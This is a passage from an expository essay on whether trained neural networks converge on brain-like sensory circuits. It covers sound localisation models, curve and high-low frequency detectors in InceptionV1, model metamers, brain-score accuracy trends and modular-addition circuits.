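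At higher frequencies, natural delays cover more of the cycle, and no single slope can represent them all. For a human head, with a longest delay of 0.66 milliseconds, a quarter-cycle delay falls within the natural range above about 380 Hz. Harper and McAlpine's more detailed calculation put the change for people at about 400 Hz. Barn owls use time differences at several thousand hertz, where an evenly spread code is best.

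These calculations support the suggestion that head size and frequency explain the difference between owls and small mammals. Ghosh and colleagues used IPDs from −90° to 90°, which cover half a cycle, and got evenly spaced dips. Retraining the network with IPDs only between −20° and 20° could test the suggestion directly by showing whether the dips stay within that range or move outside it.

Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Romain Brette studied the second stage in 2013 by comparing the Jeffress and hemispheric readouts on more realistic sounds. Both were too inaccurate to explain how well animals locate sounds, especially with background noise or unfamiliar sound frequencies. A simple neural network that learned separate weights for each direction did much better.

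Ghosh and colleagues designed their network's output layer to be of this last type, so it is not evidence that training tends to produce such a readout. The COMOB Project's background notes, which cite the 2013 paper, describe the best way to decode these responses as unsettled.

Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019) point out in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* that making a sound softer should affect the two classical readouts differently. Suppose the two sides of the brain respond with 60 and 40 spikes. If a softer sound halves both numbers, the difference falls from 20 to 10, so a hemispheric code should place the sound closer to the middle. In a Jeffress array, all the neurons become less active but the peak stays in the same place. Ihlefeld and colleagues found that human listeners hear softer sounds closer to the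 middle, which favours a code based on firing rates.

The same experiment would work on a trained network, as long as its training included sounds of different loudness. Ghosh and colleagues kept loudness constant, so their network was not trained to handle changes in it.

### Deep networks trained on realistic sounds

In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted to real-world environments*, Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott (2022) trained deep convolutional networks to estimate the direction and height of natural sound sources in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. Locating a voice in a room is much harder than locating a pure tone without echoes or noise. The simulation included the filtering effects of a human head and ears, and simulated cochleae converted the sounds into the networks' input.

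The networks located sounds accurately in realistic conditions and behaved like people in several experiments. They relied mainly on time differences between the ears for low frequencies and loudness differences for high ones. They judged a sound's height from the way the outer ear filters it, and they were less accurate when many sources were active at once. They also showed the precedence effect. When two clicks arrive from different directions a few milliseconds apart, people usually hear a single click from the direction of the first.

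Francl and McDermott then trained networks in three unnatural worlds, one without echoes, one without background noise and one without natural sounds. The networks became less like people in each case. Removing echoes eliminated the precedence effect, while the other two changes had little influence on it. This strongly supports the idea that the effect, a preference for the first sound to arrive, is an adaptation to echoes, since it helps a listener ignore reflections. It is also the kind of evidence the intermediate view requires, because changing one feature of the environment removed one specific behaviour.

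Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding in hearing*, instead changed the input by reducing the precision of phase locking, in which auditory nerve spikes follow individual cycles of a sound wave. They smoothed the simulated nerve signals, then trained networks on the result. Even a simple filter that starts to remove fluctuations above 50 Hz shrinks a 500 Hz oscillation to about a tenth of its size and removes most of the information about small time differences.

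Saddler and McDermott found that networks with precise phase locking located sounds in a more human-like way than networks without it. The precision needed differed between tasks, so no single number describes how important spike timing is for all of hearing. The result gives a reason for the auditory nerve to preserve precise timing and for the brain to use it. But coincidence detection, cancellation and a comparison of the two hemispheres all need that timing, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

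Different architectures seem to behave similarly on these tasks. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* trained several for each task, including sound localisation, and got similar results from all of them. It averaged across them as experimenters average across human participants. We would expect this agreement if hard tasks force one solution, although networks that give the same answers may still compute them differently. The paper also mentions significant discrepancies between such networks and people.

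The networks also learn differently from animals. During training, they receive the exact location of each sound, which animals rarely do. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* tested a more plausible arrangement, in which a small fixed circuit provides the feedback that trains a deep network. In one version, this circuit is a simplified lateral superior olive that can only distinguish left from right, but the deep network can still learn to estimate precise angles. A brain might therefore need only a simple inherited circuit to learn accurate localisation, and the circuit it learns need not resemble the inherited one.

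The evidence for human-like hearing in these deep networks comes from the directions they output in simulated listening experiments. It shows that their responses match those of humans on a demanding task, but not whether any hidden unit acts as a delay line or a coincidence detector. By contrast, the spiking network's task is artificial, but researchers understand much of what happens inside it.

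A convolutional network could develop Jeffress's circuit. A filter that covers several moments in time can delay one ear's signal by weighting an older sample. Adding a recent sample from the other ear and then clipping the sum gives a rough coincidence detector. If one of the weights is negative, the filter instead cancels one ear's signal against the other's. The signs of the weights would therefore be a useful first clue to which method a network uses, although later layers could reverse or combine the results.

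Deleting units would be a stronger test. If the network uses an array of coincidence detectors, removing the units tuned to one direction should make it rarely report that direction. If it uses cancellation, removing the units whose responses dip at that direction should make it report that direction too often. The output format could affect the result, so the test is worth repeating on networks like those in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, which output a continuous probability distribution over directions instead of selecting from a fixed list.

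## Whether a familiar receptive field shows what a unit does

Researchers often call a unit an edge detector because light on one side of its receptive field excites it and light on the other side inhibits it. The name describes what drives the unit, but it also implies that the network uses the unit to find edges, which may not be true.

### A network that judged curvature from shading

In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to infer a surface's curvature from its shading. The images showed smooth domes and hollows without outlines, so the task did not involve finding edges. The network had 122 input units with centre-surround receptive fields, 27 hidden units, and 24 output units that represented the direction and amount of curvature.

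After training, many of the hidden units had receptive fields like those of simple cells in V1, which neuroscientists commonly took to be detectors of edges or bars. Someone who recorded the hidden units' responses to bars of light would probably have wrongly concluded that they were edge or bar detectors too. Some of the units helped to signal the direction in which the surface curved, and others whether it bulged outwards or inwards.

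This shows that the receptive fields of simple cells in the brain are compatible with measuring curvature, but not that the cells do measure it. Their receptive fields can't settle what the cells are for, so Lehky and Sejnowski also looked at a unit's "projective field", meaning the units it sends signals to and how it affects each of them.

### The same receptive field in two roles

A very small example shows why the outgoing connections matter. Let L and R be the brightness at two neighbouring points, and take two hidden units:

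P = max(0, L − R)

Q = max(0, R − L)

P responds when the left point is brighter and Q when the right point is brighter. One network finds boundaries by adding the two outputs, because a boundary can have its bright side on the left or the right.

Another network uses the same two units to judge curvature, in a world where the lamp is always on the left. The left side of a bump faces the lamp and the right side faces away, so brightness falls from left to right. Across a hollow it rises. This network therefore subtracts Q from P:

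| Brightness (L, R) | P | Q | Boundary network, P + Q | Curvature network, P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no boundary) | 0 (flat) |
| 8, 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 (boundary) | 6 (bump) |
| 2, 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 (boundary) | −6 (hollow) |

Q has the same receptive field in both networks and would respond identically to any stimulus. Its role differs only because one outgoing weight has the opposite sign. If we force Q's output to 6 while the image is a uniform grey, the first network's output indicates a boundary and the second's indicates a hollow.

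The projective field is easy to interpret here, as it was in Lehky and Sejnowski's network, because the designer decided what each output means. In the middle of a deep network, a unit's targets are hidden units too, and we have to find out what those units do before we can interpret the connections to them. A later layer can also cancel an effect that looks large one layer earlier.

### What "detects curves" could mean

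Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested the inference from appearance to role unusually thoroughly. They studied ten units in InceptionV1, the photograph-sorting network in which Olah and colleagues had looked for recurring circuits. Each unit seemed to respond to curves of one orientation. Cammarata and colleagues separated four claims that the phrase "detects curves" might make:

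- Curves themselves drive the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- The unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- It has no second, unrelated function.
- Together, the units cover every orientation.

The first claim needed checking because many of the photographs that excited one of the units most strongly showed clocks, which have numerals and hands as well as a round rim. The experimenters drew curves from scratch and varied their radius and orientation. These simple drawings drove the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so the unit does not need a clock to respond. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference.

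They also tested angles to see whether the unit responded to any bent line. An angle excited the unit when one arm ran along the preferred curve, and rounding the corner into an arc strengthened the response. Straight edges also produced a partial response. When the stimuli were rotated, each unit's tuning curve had a single peak, and as one unit's response fell, another's rose. However, some barely visible changes in orientation or radius changed the response by several standard deviations.

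The evidence that the unit has no second function is less clear. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. Almost all the patches that excited it strongly contained a suitable curve. But the unit was active for only about 11% of patches, and mostly weakly. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of its average output.

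That leaves 45% for patches that Cammarata had put in other categories. He and his colleagues attribute this to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Their pictures of what had driven the unit revealed faint curves that he had missed. I find this only partly convincing, because such a picture emphasises whatever the unit's incoming weights favour and could make an ambiguous texture look more like a curve than it is.

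In the next layer, the same kind of description was misleading for one unit, even though its tuning curve was accurate. The unit looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles, but the photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* concludes that it is better to think of this unit as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

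### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

None of these experiments shows how the network computes curvature in the image. Researchers have to read the weights to learn that. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the work in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters combine into rough line segments, which combine into lines and small curves, which combine into the final detectors. At each step, a unit gives positive weight to segments that lie along the shape it prefers. For an arch, these would be a rising segment on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right.

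The ten detectors use rotated versions of much the same arrangement. Many of the units that feed them also come in rotated sets, so understanding one member of a set largely means understanding the others. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account of the curve circuit by building it themselves. One of them chose about 50,000 weights by hand, according to Shah, without looking at the trained values. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the trained units did.

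Building working detectors by hand gives much better evidence of an algorithm than a tuning curve does, because a vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced them. It shows that the proposed steps are enough to produce the responses, but not that the trained circuit uses only those steps. The hand-built version could not handle the colours and textures that the trained one tolerates, so the explanation leaves out part of what the trained circuit does.

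The comparison also covers only the detectors' responses to drawings, not how the rest of InceptionV1 uses those responses. A harder test is to replace the trained units with the hand-built ones and measure how much of the network's accuracy on photographs remains.

Later work has questioned whether single units are the right parts to explain. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activity much as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding represents an image patch. Gorton found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from any individual unit and that filled gaps in the known set of orientations. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable patterns. When a network spreads a feature over several units in this way, each unit's receptive field shows only part of the feature, and deleting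 one unit damages several features.

### High-low frequency detectors

Biologists already knew of neurons that respond to curves, so researchers had some idea of what to look for. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) examined a feature they had not expected, which Olah and colleagues had mentioned. These high-low frequency detectors are fifteen units in one early layer of InceptionV1 that prefer fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other.

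The photographs that excited these units often showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also responded where the level of detail changed without any object ending, as in the text of a watermark. It is therefore more accurate to say that they respond to changes in the level of detail than to call them boundary detectors, which would be the natural guess about their purpose.

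Schubert and colleagues found that the detectors' incoming weights were simpler than they might have been, because all the detectors drew on the same two groups of units in the layer below. They separated the groups by splitting the table of weights into two sets, each with its own spatial arrangement, and then tested the groups with synthetic patterns. One group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and orientation made little difference to either. The network therefore builds these oriented detectors by placing parts that largely ignore orientation side by side, though it could have used parts that already had an orientation. The fine-pattern group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse-pattern group does the reverse.

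The detectors' outgoing weights connect them to units that help detect boundaries. These make up eight of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors. One of the eight, which responds to vertical boundaries, receives excitation from detectors for fine detail on the left and from detectors for fine detail on the right. Like the network above that adds P and Q, it doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements. It also combines these inputs with edges and colour contrasts, so a change in the level of detail is only one of several cues it uses.

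Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet and two other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the three networks whose weights they analysed for comparison, the detectors again combined a fine-pattern component with a coarse-pattern one. The detectors in these artificial networks therefore match in both filters and construction, which is a much closer similarity than responding most strongly to the same type of picture.

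### The same feature in a mouse?

Olah and colleagues hoped researchers would find a feature in a network first and in an animal later. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first preprint 2023) may describe such a feature.

Researchers showed photographs to mice while recording from thousands of neurons in V1, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used this model to search for the image that would excite each neuron most, then generated 20 more images per neuron that were as different from one another as possible while still having a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image, so the model somewhat overestimated the responses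 but was largely right.

For many neurons, the 20 images differed in only part of the receptive field. One part needed a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any piece of a preferred texture. Images that Ding and colleagues built this way produced 86% of the response to the original 20, whereas images that filled the whole field with a piece of texture produced only 31%. In about 77% of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did.

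A fine side and a coarse side do sound like InceptionV1's detectors, and the search made no assumption that such cells existed. That makes a selective comparison less likely than if the experimenters had gone looking for them. But the details agree less well:

| | InceptionV1 units | Mouse V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine detail, largely regardless of orientation | Pieces of one preferred texture |
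| Coarse side | Coarse detail, largely regardless of orientation | One fixed pattern |
| Components that feed them | A fine-pattern group and a coarse-pattern group | Unknown |

The mouse neurons also depend more on the sliding part of the best image than on the fixed part. When Ding and colleagues blanked out the fixed part, the response remained at 74%, but when they blanked out the sliding part, it fell to 33%. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the weights from the two groups are nearly symmetrical.

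To test how the neurons respond to boundaries, Ding and colleagues took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different gratings. For 99% of the neurons, the picture that excited them most contained a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in level of detail for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. A neuron that detects only changes in detail should respond weakly to a boundary defined by orientation alone. This test also took place entirely inside the predictive model, and the mice did not see these pictures.

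A separate dataset combines recordings with electron microscopy, which shows how the neurons are wired. In these data, neurons tolerated more variation in their images than the neurons that sent them signals did. The difference was 0.16 on an index of variety, slightly larger than the 0.14 for pairs of neurons that lay close enough to connect but didn't. This suggests that tolerance builds up from cell to cell, but it doesn't show whether a mouse neuron combines a fine-pattern signal with a coarse-pattern one.

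The comparison with artificial networks appears only in the discussion, and its wording has become more cautious. In an April 2025 version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues described a "striking resemblance" and suggested in the abstract that universal representations govern biological and artificial vision. In the published article, they write that the property "closely parallels" the artificial detectors, and the abstract no longer mentions universality. So far, the match is in responses and partly in filters. Showing the same set of gratings to the mice and to InceptionV1 would be a simple way to test how far the match extends.

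### A processor as a test of the methods

Tuning curves and deletions are methods from neuroscience, which has no complete account of the brain to check their results against. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a system that engineers understand fully, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

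Some transistors had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the pixel that the console had just displayed, but they had no direct part in setting that brightness. Inferring their function from their tuning would repeat the mistake about edge detectors, this time in a system whose workings are known.

Deleting transistors was not much more helpful. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. A transistor that is necessary only for Donkey Kong carries out some elementary operation that the other two games happen not to depend on, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording concluded that the standard analyses revealed interesting structure in the data but not how the processor handles information.

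One common reply is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. It runs on a clock, has little redundancy, and uses the same few circuits for every program, so no part could be devoted to one game. Neurons may be more specialised. Jonas and Kording acknowledged the differences. Another reply is that they applied the methods mechanically, whereas a good experimenter starts with a hypothesis and chooses behaviours that could refute it. Testing the processor on single instructions, such as adding two numbers, would have been far more informative than testing it on whole games.

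Both replies seem fair to me, but the second concedes the main point, that the methods depend on already having a good idea of what the parts might do. Being able to see every weight in an artificial network doesn't solve this problem, since Jonas and Kording could see every transistor and connection too. The work on curve detectors got further because it proposed particular steps and then rebuilt them, and because the network's units correspond, at least roughly, to things people can name.

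### Removing, editing and predicting

Researchers studying vision networks now commonly describe a circuit and then intervene on the network, for example by removing everything outside the circuit. Andrade (2025) scored the connections in AlexNet by how much each contributed to recognising one category, removed those with the lowest scores, and checked that the remaining circuit still worked on new images. Using new images guards against a circuit being tailored to the images used to find it. In similar work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the full network's score on a test of the category unit's original function.

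Such a result shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the network needs it. If two units carry the same signal and either can trigger the output, each is sufficient, but deleting just one has no effect. Researchers therefore need to test both the circuit alone and the network without it.

Removing a unit by setting its output to zero can be misleading if the unit is normally active. A curve detector is inactive for most image patches, so setting it to zero usually has the same effect on the next layer as the absence of a curve. In Ghosh and colleagues' sound-locating network, hidden units signal a phase by slowing down, so setting one to zero creates a false signal. Replacing a unit's output with its average value, or with its value for a different stimulus, avoids some of these errors.

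Editing a circuit to change behaviour in a chosen way is more demanding. Rajaram reported doing this in a 2024 poster on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Writing in a picture can mislead CLIP. According to the Alignment Newsletter, it classified an apple as an iPod after someone taped a label reading "iPod" to the fruit. Rajaram separated circuits for text from circuits for images. Removing 6% of the connections in one layer raised CLIP's accuracy on adversarial images, which are designed to fool it, from 3% to 87%. A researcher who can make such an edit has used an account of the circuit to predict the edit's effect, which a list of the pictures that activate it most would not have made possible.

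Interventions have also shown that conspicuous units may not matter much. Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one category, which makes them look important. Meta AI (2020) described an experiment that penalized this selectivity during training. Reducing it had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, so networks can do the task without such units, even though ordinary training produces them. A network that already relies on its selective units might still lose accuracy if someone deleted them.

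These tests support claims at different levels:

| Test | Level of match it can establish |
|---|---|
| Tuning curves and synthetic stimuli | Responses, for the kinds of stimulus tried |
| Mapping receptive fields | Filters |
| Reading the weights and checking intermediate signals | Algorithm, if the biological steps are known too |
| Rebuilding the circuit by hand | That the proposed algorithm is sufficient |
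| Removing or editing parts, with the result predicted beforehand | Causal organisation, if the same intervention has the same effect in the animal |

Researchers have rarely met the condition in the last row. Andrade and Rajaram's experiments were all on artificial networks, so they can support an explanation of those networks but can't show that a brain works the same way. High-low frequency detectors would be a good test case. If Schubert and colleagues are right about what these detectors do, deleting all fifteen from InceptionV1 should weaken its boundary units' responses where only the level of detail changes, and leave their responses to brightness and colour edges mostly intact. If the mouse neurons have the same role, silencing them should weaken their target cells' responses to changes in detail but not to brightness and colour edges.

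## How far the resemblance extends past the first stages

Most of the close matches so far are between the first few layers of a network and the first few stages of a sensory pathway. Even the high-low frequency detectors are only about a third of the way through their networks. The claim that later layers resemble later brain areas needs separate evidence, because the same early filters can feed quite different computations.

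### Stimuli that only the network recognises

Each layer of a network discards some differences between its inputs. For example, the boundary and curvature networks contain the units P = max(0, L − R) and Q = max(0, R − L). The brightness pairs (8, 2) and (7, 1) both give P = 6 and Q = 0, so no later layer can respond to them differently. If the next layer only adds P and Q, the pair (2, 8) also gives the same output, 6. Stimuli that differ physically but produce the same activity at some stage are metamers for that stage. In a network whose signals only run forwards, metamers for one stage are also metamers for every later stage, and later stages can add more.

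Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to test whether people ignore the same differences as networks do:

1. They gave a network a natural image or sound and recorded the activity at one stage.
2. Starting from random noise, they used gradient descent to change the noise, leaving the weights alone, until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage.
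3. They checked that the match was far closer than for random pairs of natural stimuli, and that the network still gave the same answer.
4. They asked people to identify the result.

The vision experiments covered ten networks trained on large collections of photographs, and people chose among 16 categories. The hearing experiments covered two networks trained to recognise words, and people listened to a two-second clip and picked the word in the middle of it from a list of 793.

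People usually recognised metamers from the early stages. They recognised fewer from deeper stages, and for images their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked or sounded like noise, although the networks classified them the same way as the originals.

The good results at early stages are weak evidence about V1, because early layers discard so little that their metamers closely resemble the original picture. A network that just copied its input would pass the test at every stage. The failures are more informative because they show that the late layers treat many things as equivalent that people don't, so those layers can't be a full account of how people recognise objects or words. The brain might still contain similar representations alongside others.

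Networks that learned without category labels, or were trained to rely less on texture, had late metamers about as unrecognisable as those of standard networks. Adversarial training, which slightly alters the training examples to fool the network, made late metamers considerably more recognisable in both vision and hearing, but people still recognised them less well than natural stimuli.

A comparison by Feather and colleagues bears on whether a V1-like first stage makes the rest of a network more like the brain. They tested two versions of AlexNet. One began with fixed Gabor filters and had noise added to their responses during training. The other blurred its signals before discarding samples, which prevents fine patterns from appearing as coarse ones. The two were equally hard to fool with adversarial images, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, mostly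 because of a difference at intermediate stages. Starting with V1-like filters therefore improved later stages less than fixing how the network reduced its resolution.

Scores for predicting brain activity didn't reflect these differences. Across 26 visual networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers was not significantly related to how well it predicted neurons in any of four visual areas. The correlation across the auditory cortex as a whole was −0.06.

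### Quirks of individual networks

Most other networks also failed to recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers, even when they had been trained on the same photographs. Other networks tended to succeed and fail on the same metamers as people. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore specific to that network.

This poses a problem for the view that hard tasks force one solution. Cao and Yamins use sorting photographs into 1,000 categories as an example of a hard task, yet these networks, which were trained on it, became insensitive to different things. A defender could reply that people may have individual quirks too, though nobody can check this without access to a person's neural responses at each stage. Feather and colleagues answer that adversarial training and the blurring step removed many of the networks' quirks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have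 them.

A later experiment separated the quirks of individual networks from what the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that metamers made from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, then made metamers for several convolutional networks at once by switching between them every few steps. With a suitable procedure, these metamers looked natural and recognisable. The late layers of different networks therefore do converge in part, but an explanation taken from one network will mix what they share with that network's peculiarities.

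### Do more accurate networks match the brain better?

If a demanding task pushes networks towards the brain's solution, networks that perform better should match the brain more closely. They did for several years after AlexNet, especially in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area in primates that responds to objects and faces.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 IT neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 pictures. The researchers shifted each picture between presentations so that different parts fell in the neurons' receptive fields, which let them map the parts that drove the neurons. For every layer of a network, they fitted weighted sums of the units' activity to some of the recordings and used them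 to predict the responses to a picture they had left out. They then divided the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allowed. Each network's score came from its best layer.

The more accurate of these networks tended to predict the neurons less well. The best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background, whereas the neurons responded mostly to faces, other objects and cues that accompany faces. In one of the paper's examples, however, a network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

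Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the best predictions of Brain-Score's IT data improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on one version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. A different measure showed a similar reversal. People playing an online game had marked the parts of pictures they found useful for recognising objects, and the most accurate networks relied on different parts.

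Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, reached a more favourable conclusion using over 600 networks and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They also predicted responses from weighted sums of a layer's activity, but used ordinary correlation and averaged over brain areas and datasets. More accurate networks matched the brain better, although the gains shrank at the highest accuracies. Networks with different architectures ended up matching the brain about equally well. An earlier study of monkey data, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), found the same levelling off for neurons, while agreement with people's behaviour kept improving.

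The choice of networks may explain part of the disagreement. Gokce and colleagues based their trends on networks trained under controlled conditions that varied systematically in size and amount of training data. The studies that found a decline used published networks, which differ in many ways. The 2025 trend lines also follow only the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. Averaging over many brain areas could also hide a decline in IT. Both sides agree that, beyond some point, higher accuracy improves the match little or not at all.

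The training task seems to matter more at that point. When Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects using the parts of pictures that people find useful, the networks predicted activity in IT significantly better. Gokce and colleagues trained a network on brain recordings as well as photographs. Its match to the brain rose slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

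Yamins and Nayebi's theory can accommodate a plateau. Lowering the permitted error can only raise m, the number of units that the task requires. But the most accurate networks also tend to be larger, so m/d, the fraction of their units that must match, needn't rise. This explanation also makes accuracy a poor guide to whether the theorem applies.

A network's score can also rise without any change to the network. The biggest improvements that Gokce and colleagues found came from fitting the weighted sums to more recordings. They note that better prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism, much as Bowers and colleagues had argued.

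### Vision transformers and their first filters

Many recent networks in these comparisons are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can classify images very well by cutting them into square patches and treating the patches like words in a sentence. The first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers. Later layers use attention, which mixes information from the other patches into each one, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain.

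The first layer is still a set of filters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that it is equivalent to a convolution whose filters move a whole patch at a time rather than one pixel. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the layer applies its 16 × 16 pixel filters at only 196 positions, and an edge that crosses a border between patches is split in two.

Whether these filters are Gabor-like depends on the network. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) reports that the filters of two transformers trained with different methods, DINOv2 and DeiT III, look qualitatively different. It shows the filters' principal components, the main patterns they have in common. Like the energy profiles that Chowers and Weiss compared, these components can look the same for Gabor filters and gratings, so they can't show whether the filters are Gabor-like.

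Training may also put little pressure on transformers to develop neat individual filters, because they don't clip the first layer's output before mixing it. ConvMixer, a patch-based network without attention, applies a smoothed form of clipping straight after its patch filters. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) reports that these filters include Gabor-like stripes and blobs of colour, although some look like noise. They also look more structured than the filters of MLP-Mixer, which has no clipping at that point. This fits the suggestion that clipping helps to select oriented filters, but the two networks differ in other ways.

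Comparing responses instead of filters gives mixed results. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compared the responses of large vision models, many of them transformers, with people's ability to detect faint patterns. Rank correlations with human sensitivity ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.9, depending on the model and which property of the pattern varied.

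### Do later layers still follow the cortex?

The order of a transformer's layers broadly follows the order of visual areas. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) used DINOv3, a transformer, to predict people's brain activity as they looked at photographs. Its lowest layers best predicted V1, and its highest layers best predicted areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The correlation between an area's distance from V1 and the layer that best predicted it was 0.38, which leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. Layer order matched the timing of brain responses much more closely, with earlier layers predicting earlier responses and a correlation of 0.96.

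An orderly sequence is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that builds complex features from simple ones will have the simple ones first. The order also depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) found this order in several models, but the last layer of SAM, a network that outlines objects, matched both early visual cortex and one higher-level area. Outlining an object requires fine spatial detail, which a network that only names objects can discard.

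Architecture also matters more in deeper layers. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compared networks with electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Convolutional networks and transformers matched it about equally well in their early layers, but transformers matched the later part of the brain's response better. The paper suggests that convolutional networks lose information as they compress it towards a fixed list of categories.

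A network that processes signals like the brain doesn't necessarily learn like the brain. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) examined the error signals that backpropagation sends backwards through DINOv3 during training. If the brain sent similar corrections from later visual areas to earlier ones, these signals would follow the order of those areas in reverse. They predicted some brain activity, but didn't follow that order.

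### Why early stages are a favourable case

At least two features of early sensory problems favour convergence. Animals and networks receive inputs with the same statistics, since edges in photographs resemble edges in a forest, and sound takes the same time to cross a real head as a simulated one. The computations are also local. A motion detector with four signals has ten possible products, whereas one with 100 signals has 5,050. Later stages combine more signals, and what they should compute depends on the animal's or network's task.

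Third, neuroscientists have only a few standard models of early circuits, so they tend to describe a new network in terms of the nearest one. This can make networks look more alike than they are. Poleg-Polsky's search found four motion detectors that weren't among the textbook designs, and the sound-locating network at first seemed to detect coincidences.

If shared sensory statistics and local computation were the whole explanation, separately trained networks should not converge on tasks that have neither.

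### Circuits for clock arithmetic

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. A network can solve it by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, and there is more than one way to assign them:

| Angle per hour | 7 becomes | 8 becomes | Total | Hour at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 210° | 240° | 90° | 3 |
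| 150° | 330° | 120° | 90° | 3 |

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on a family of problems that includes clock arithmetic and combining two reorderings of five objects. They concluded that the networks represented each input as a matrix, multiplied the matrices and read off the answer. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations by an angle. Removing the parts of a network that were important under this explanation destroyed its performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

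All the networks used this family of methods, but which members of the family each one used depended on its random starting weights. In clock arithmetic, for example, one network might use 30° per hour and another 150°. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality (shared principles) and against strong universality (the same circuits in every network). An explanation of one network would correctly describe the method of another, but could be wrong about which parts to delete to stop the second network working.

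Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported a deeper difference between networks. Some seemed to add the angles (the "clock" method), while others added arrows pointing at those angles (the "pizza" method). The sum of two arrows points halfway between them, so a network can double that angle to get the total of the two angles. But the sum is short when the arrows point in very different directions. On a clock face, where each hour is 30°, two arrows of length 1 have a sum of length 1.73 if they point at hours 1 and 3, but of length 0 if they point at hours 1 and 7.

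Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the question in hundreds of networks by analysing groups of units together. They found that the supposed clock networks also add arrows. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, as expected for a sum of arrows, and the units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. The clock networks had seemed to be a counterexample to convergence because their units had been studied in the wrong way.

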